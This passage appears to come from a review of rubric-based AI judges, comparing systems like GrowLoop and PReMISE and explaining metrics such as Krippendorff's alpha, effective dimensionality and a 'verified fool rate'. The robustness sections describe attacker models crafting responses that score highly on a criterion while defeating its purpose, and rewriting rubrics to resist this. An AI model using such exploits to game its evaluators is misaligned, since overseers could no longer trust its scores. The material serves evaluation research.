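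| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent responses | 34.4% | 0.351 |

One excellent pair helped more than one good pair, as the theory predicts. But training against the first draft of the rubric won fewer comparisons than copying a strong model's responses, so training against a rubric isn't worthwhile if the rubric is poor. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 both write the criteria and judge the comparisons, to rule out differences between the standards used in training and testing. The win rates therefore measure how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores, which are based on physicians' criteria, are better evidence that the responses improved.

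## How the properties are measured

Lin and colleagues mark whether GrowLoop and four other judges have the five properties. A tick means that the judge has the property, a triangle that it has it partly, and a cross that it doesn't have it:

| Property | Language model without a rubric | Arena-Hard prompt | Inverse Constitutional AI | RM-R1 | GrowLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | △ | ✓ | ✓ | × | ✓ |
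| Dimensional | × | × | ✓ | × | ✓ |
| Editable | × | ✓ | ✓ | × | ✓ |
| Evolvable | × | × | × | × | ✓ |
| Tacit-aware | × | × | △ | × | ✓ |

GrowLoop is the only judge with five ticks. But Lin and colleagues chose and defined the properties, and marked their own system along with its competitors, so the marks are worth comparing with the definitions.

### Checking the marks

The table wrongly gives RM-R1 a cross for "interpretable". The definition requires only that a judge output a rationale, and RM-R1 writes out its reasoning, and often its criteria, before it picks a winner. Skywork-Reward-V2 would merit the cross because it outputs only a number. Lin and colleagues tested its accuracy but left it out of the table, where RM-R1 is the only reward model.

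The triangle for the language model without a rubric is also hard to explain, because the model can write reasons as easily without a rubric as it can with the Arena-Hard prompt, which gets a tick. Lin and colleagues may have meant a stricter property, that the reasons refer to a stated standard, but then RM-R1 would deserve some credit for writing criteria.

Findeis and colleagues' Inverse Constitutional AI gets only a triangle for "tacit-aware", which seems harsh. Its rules are cruder than GrowLoop's, but the definition concerns where the criteria came from, and both methods extracted theirs from the same rated conversations. Its tick for "dimensional" looks generous, because the judge uses the whole list of rules to predict one winner.

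GrowLoop is the only judge in the table with a tick for "evolvable", which makes that tick the most important mark. A triangle would be fairer, because GrowLoop needs new expert labels before it can add a dimension for a new kind of failure, and Lin and colleagues haven't yet reported adding one this way.

With these corrections, GrowLoop would still have the most ticks, but its lead would be smaller, particularly over Inverse Constitutional AI.

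### Whether the properties are independent

The five properties can't be entirely independent of each other, although Lin and colleagues call them "orthogonal". A system can't revise its rules automatically unless it has rules, and nobody can externalise tacit criteria without writing them down. A judge without written criteria therefore lacks both properties by definition.

The marks don't look independent either. If we put the judges in the order RM-R1, no rubric, Arena-Hard, Inverse Constitutional AI and GrowLoop, no judge has a worse mark than the one before it on any property. If the properties were independent, one judge would usually be ahead of another on some properties and behind it on others. Five judges are too few to settle this, and other choices would have broken the pattern. ArmoRM, for instance, gives separate scores but no written reasons, and the Arena-Hard prompt does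 the reverse.

The table omits properties that favour reward models. If it had a row for giving the same response the same score every time, or for scoring without generating text, Skywork-Reward-V2 would get a tick and GrowLoop would get a cross or a triangle.

### What a tick leaves out

A table of this kind can rule out a property without an experiment. For example, if a judge has no lasting text, people can't edit its rules. But a tick shows only that a judge has a feature, and the feature may not work well.

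GrowLoop's tick for "dimensional" is an example. Lin and colleagues had four language models of different strength answer the 500 test conversations, and the models ranked in the same order on all 18 dimensions. They treat this as evidence that the rubric ranks models consistently. But a judge that formed one overall impression and repeated it 18 times would produce the same result.

Some evidence suggests that the separate scores from GrowLoop's judge contain separate information. Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest on factual accuracy and Qwen3.5-Plus scored lowest on length, so the models had different weaknesses. But the definition only requires separate scores, so GrowLoop would meet it even if those scores all contained the same information. Researchers would have to measure how much the information in the scores differs.

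### An audit with numbers

In *PReMISE* (2026), Roy, Pujari and colleagues at Amazon measured how rubrics behave when a judge model uses them. A judge using a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows 30. Reading the rubric doesn't reveal this problem, so *PReMISE* tests the rubric and the judge together.

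The PReMISE paper compares six sources of reusable rubrics. Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ derive criteria from preference data, and AgentEval derives them from a description of the task. In PReMISE, the paper's own method, a language model lists 5 to 15 differences between the responses in each preference pair and then merges similar ones. It merges two criteria only if no response could do well on one and badly on the other.

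Roy and colleagues ran each method on four collections of preference pairs. They used 1,000 pairs from each collection to extract criteria, 500 for most of the audit and another 3,000 to test accuracy. The audit covers structure, reliability, preference fit and robustness.

To measure structure, three judge models vote on whether each criterion tests only one thing, is internally consistent, can be checked from the available text, is concrete and has clear limits. A criterion gets one point for each requirement it meets, up to five.

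The main measure of reliability is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between judges with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

The statistic α measures agreement between judge models and doesn't involve people. It is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. If they disagree half as much as expected by chance, α is 0.5. Roy and colleagues had three models score responses from 0 to 10 and gave larger disagreements more weight, so scores of 3 and 7 lower a rubric's α more than scores of 5 and 6.

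Preference fit includes accuracy, the share of new pairs on which a judge using the rubric picks the preferred response. It also includes two measures of how the rubric works. One of them is applicability, the average share of a rubric's criteria that are relevant to a prompt. If 12 of 20 criteria are relevant to a tax question, applicability for that question is 60%.

Effective dimensionality estimates how many separate things the criteria measure. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the scores' covariance matrix, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. With p for each eigenvalue's share of the total,

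$$\text{EffDim} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Suppose a rubric has two criteria whose scores vary equally. If the scores are uncorrelated, each share is 0.5 and the effective dimensionality is 2. If their correlation is 0.9, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05 and the effective dimensionality is 1.2, so the two criteria measure little more than one would. GrowLoop's 18 dimensions need this kind of measurement. But random errors also make scores look independent. A judge that scored 20 criteria at random would have an effective dimensionality close to 20, so the measure is informative only when the scores are reliable.

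For robustness, an attacking model reads a criterion and writes responses designed to score well on it while violating its purpose. The judge scores them, and a third model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring response really is an exploit. The verified fool rate is

$$\text{VFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{score}_i \ge 7]\; V_i$$

where N is the number of attacks and V is 1 if the third model confirms the exploit and 0 otherwise. If the judge gives 7 or more to 300 of 500 attacks, and the third model confirms 232 of those, the fool rate is 46.4%.

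### No source leads on everything

The audit of the six sources gave these results, with applicability and effective dimensionality measured only on the UltraFeedback collection:

| Source | Structure (out of 5) | α | Fool rate | Applicability | Effective dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.44 | .558 | 51.7% | 63% | 4 | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | .319 | 29.7% | 3% | 10 | 68.7% |
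| AutoRule | 2.12 | .513 | 50.2% | 40% | 18 | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | .358 | 43.9% | 75% | 7 | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | .582 | 33.0% | 82% | 3 | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 4.21 | .531 | 46.4% | 58% | 15 | 65.0% |

CritiQ has the best structure, AgentEval has the highest agreement and applicability, AutoRule has the most dimensions, and Auto-Rubric has the lowest fool rate and the highest accuracy. Auto-Rubric's α and fool rate exclude HelpSteer3, one of the four collections, because Roy and colleagues have no results for it.

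They describe their own rubrics as the only "undominated" ones, meaning that no other source is at least as good on every measure. The table contradicts this, because other sources lead on some measures, and a source that leads on any measure can't be dominated. Readers can spot the mistake because the table gives numbers, which are easier to check than the reasoning behind a tick.

Agreement between judges was a poor guide to how well a rubric resisted gaming. On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, agreement (α) was .811 among judges using AgentEval's rubric and .805 among those using Inverse Constitutional AI's. The attacks fooled the judge 29.5% of the time with AgentEval's rubric and 68.7% of the time with Inverse Constitutional AI's. Judges can agree on a criterion because it is simple, and some simple criteria are easy to satisfy without a good answer.

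α also depends on what the judges are scoring. PReMISE's rubrics had an α of .719 on HH-RLHF but only .304 on a set of expert questions. An α from one dataset therefore can't be compared with an α from another.

Accuracy differs little between the sources. On average, each of Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria applies to only 3% of the prompts, so fewer than one applies to a typical prompt, yet judges using them matched people's choices most often. These judges were probably relying mostly on standards they had already learned. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a rubric describes people's standards, unless the same judge is much less accurate without the rubric.

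### Two repairs

Roy and colleagues also tried to repair the weaknesses they found in their rubrics. PReMISE had favoured criteria that often separate two responses, even if people didn't consistently prefer the response that met them. Length is an example, because responses usually differ in length but people may prefer the longer one only half the time. The first repair keeps a criterion only if the preferred response scores higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs, and it leaves the criteria it keeps unchanged.

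The other repair rewrites criteria to make them harder to exploit. A language model reviews cases where a criterion led to a wrong score and proposes an edit from a fixed list of types, such as naming something the judge must not reward, capping the score or splitting the criterion. The system accepts the edit if it lowers the fool rate on separate data without lowering agreement by more than a set amount.

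| Version of the rubrics | Accuracy | α | Fool rate | Applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 65.0% | .531 | 46.4% | 58% |
| Criteria selected by preference | 68.6% | .499 | 43.2% | 34% |
| Criteria rewritten, agreement protected | 64.9% | .519 | 36.0% | 58% |
| Criteria rewritten, agreement ignored | 64.8% | .488 | 29.9% | 55% |

Each repair improved its target measure. Selecting criteria raised PReMISE's accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, only matching Auto-Rubric, and the remaining criteria apply to far fewer prompts. Rewriting criteria lowered the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, but slightly reduced agreement and didn't improve accuracy. No version has both gains. When Roy and colleagues combined the repairs, the fool rate averaged about 38% across the four collections and α fell to about .47.

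The rewriting experiment is useful evidence about editability because changing only the rubric's text made a fixed judge harder to fool. But a model proposed the edits and the system discarded those that didn't work, so the experiment doesn't show that a person who edits a rubric can predict the result.

The fool rates are also uncertain. A majority of three human annotators agreed with the model that confirms exploits in 72.7% of the cases it flagged. If that held for both versions, people would confirm fool rates of about 34% before rewriting and 26% after, which is still an improvement. A better attacker could raise both rates. Roy and colleagues didn't train a model against the repaired rubrics, so it isn't known whether the rubrics would resist exploitation during training.

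The accuracy gain also depends on the judge. Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three judges, was less accurate with the rubrics of selected criteria than with no rubric. A 20-criterion rubric can evidently distract a weaker model more than it helps, even if the criteria describe people's preferences well.

### Right and wrong on single criteria

A judge can misjudge some criteria and still pick the right response in a pair, so accuracy on pairs can hide these errors. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests judgements on one criterion at a time. Each of its 3,486 items consists of an instruction, a real response from a language model and one criterion, and the judge decides whether the response meets that criterion.

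Pan and colleagues produced most of the labels with models. Four judges first assessed each response against its whole list of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then assessed the disputed criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, the item went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and each made a decision. The item went into the hard set if those two agreed. Human annotators checked 160 items and agreed with 85.0% of the labels.

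The results use balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that responses met and on criteria that they didn't, so guessing earns 50%:

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
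| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, did little better than guessing on the hard set. Pan and colleagues had removed everything that their four judges found straightforward, so this result doesn't measure GPT-4o's error rate on ordinary criteria. The top scores are also hard to interpret, because o3 helped set the labels, which gives it an advantage. If about 15% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would score only about 85%. Developers have since released stronger models.

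Pan and colleagues also compared assessing one criterion per call with assessing the whole list together. GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with the whole list, and Qwen2.5-32B reached 77.4% and 69.9%. Huynh and colleagues likewise found that separate calls improved results on yes/no questions. However, Pan and colleagues' design favours separate calls because the labels came from judgements of one criterion at a time.

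These figures are for judges that wrote their reasons before the verdict. Accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower when judges gave no reasons. This is a good argument for asking a judge to reason first, but it doesn't show that the reasons are faithful.

GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 scored the same responses from a small model. The choice of judge mattered most with the quickest method, in which the judges assessed whole lists without giving reasons. The responses' score then ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges used separate calls and gave reasons, it ranged from 62% to 74%. The better method roughly halved the gap, but 12 points is still enough to change which of two chatbots seems better.

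Accuracy also varied with the kind of criterion. GPT-4o judged the required order of items correctly only 61.3% of the time, compared with 79.0% for style and tone. GPT-OSS-120B reached 94.7% on order but was least accurate on whether a response stayed in its assigned role. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular rubric. Code is often better than an AI judge for checking criteria about format.

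### Coverage of what people look for

A judge may apply every criterion correctly and still miss something that the rubric leaves out. Researchers usually look for omissions by comparing generated criteria with ones that people wrote. Dhole counts the share of the human criteria that have no close match:

$$\text{Missed} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j\, s(c_i, \hat{c}_j) < \tau\Big]$$

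Here c stands for the m human criteria, ĉ for the generated ones, s for the similarity of two criteria on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ for the minimum similarity that counts as a match. If seven of ten human criteria have a match, the generated rubric misses 30% of them. Reversing the comparison gives the share of generated criteria that match no human criterion, and comparing the generated criteria with each other shows how many are redundant.

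*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure to test whether automatic revision makes rubrics more complete. Its rubrics assess whether an AI agent picked the right "skills", followed their steps, combined them in the right order and checked the result. Skills are written procedures, often with scripts, for particular kinds of work. The rubrics cover these steps because an agent can sometimes finish a task by trial and error after picking the wrong skill or skipping a required check.

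A language model revises each rubric after seeing some of the agents' attempts. The system accepts a revision only if it also improves the rubric on other attempts that this model hasn't seen. To measure the effect, human annotators listed the key points for 50 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the rubrics against the lists:

| Measure | First rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Human key points covered | 71.56% | 83.70% |
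| Requirements that the task doesn't support | 2.00% | 0.00% |
| Same decision as people to accept or reject an attempt | 82% | 96% |

The revised rubrics covered more of what people considered important without adding unsupported requirements. This is better evidence that automatic revision works than a rising score on the data used to revise them, because the key points came from people outside the revision process. But a single model did the checking, and Zhu and colleagues describe the test as a judge-assisted audit, not a new human study.

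The test also doesn't show whether a rubric would adapt if agents began to fail in a way that nobody had listed, which is the main claim about evolvable judges. The annotators' list was fixed, so higher coverage shows only that revision filled gaps in the first draft.

Zhu and colleagues found that the revised rubrics were more useful than the first ones. They trained small models on successful attempts that also scored at least 0.95 on the rubric. A 4-billion-parameter model then completed 24% of the test tasks when the attempts were selected with the revised rubric, 16% with the first rubric, and 6% when they were selected by success alone. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 32%, 28% and 18%. With about 50 test tasks, the difference between the two rubrics is only two to four tasks. The advantage over selecting by success alone is larger and more convincing.

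Two rubrics can use different criteria and still rank responses the same way, so comparing the text of their criteria can miss their agreement. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) instead score responses from many models with a generated rubric and with an expert's, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. By this measure, their generated rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics 9% better than the best alternative method's did.

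One measure of accuracy compares rubric scores with human preferences, but only for pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale. This avoids treating small random differences as preferences. However, a rubric can then look accurate by giving most pairs similar scores, because those pairs are not counted. Accuracy should therefore always be reported with the share of pairs it covers.

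Tkachenko and colleagues add a requirement they call headroom, which is that a rubric should still separate good responses from better ones when stronger models appear. A developer can test this by writing the rubric without the strongest available model, then using the rubric to score that model's responses. If those responses all get full marks despite obvious differences in quality, the rubric already needs an update.

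### A test for each property

A claim about a judge is more informative when readers can tell what result would refute it. The table below replaces each tick with such a claim. Researchers have run tests that could have refuted the claims for three of the properties, but only parts of such tests for the other two.

| Property | Claim | Test that could refute it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | The reasons name what moved the verdict | Change one irrelevant factor and rerun the judge. The claim fails if verdicts change and the reasons don't mention the factor. | Marioriyad and colleagues, with the cue acknowledgment rate |
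| Dimensional | Each score measures a separate quality | Check whether the scores vary independently and are right on each criterion. The claim fails if they all follow one overall impression. | Roy and colleagues for independence, Pan and colleagues for correctness; Feuer and colleagues tested whether the scores explain the overall grade |
| Editable | A changed rule changes the verdicts it should and no others | Change the meaning of a rule, then only its wording, and compare both with a plain rerun. The claim fails if rewording has as much effect as a change of meaning. | Weng and colleagues, though they didn't report whether the right verdicts changed |
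| Evolvable | The rules come to cover a new kind of failure without help | Introduce a failure that the rubric doesn't cover, let the system update, and score new examples along with anchor cases. The claim fails if the new failures still pass or sound responses now fail. | Only in part: Zhu and colleagues measured coverage of a fixed list |
| Tacit-aware | The criteria capture standards that people apply but hadn't stated | Predict the same people's choices on new cases, with and without the criteria, and ask them whether they accept the criteria. The claim fails if prediction doesn't improve or they reject the criteria. | Only in part: Lin and colleagues predicted their experts' ratings of new replies but didn't report asking whether they accepted the rules |
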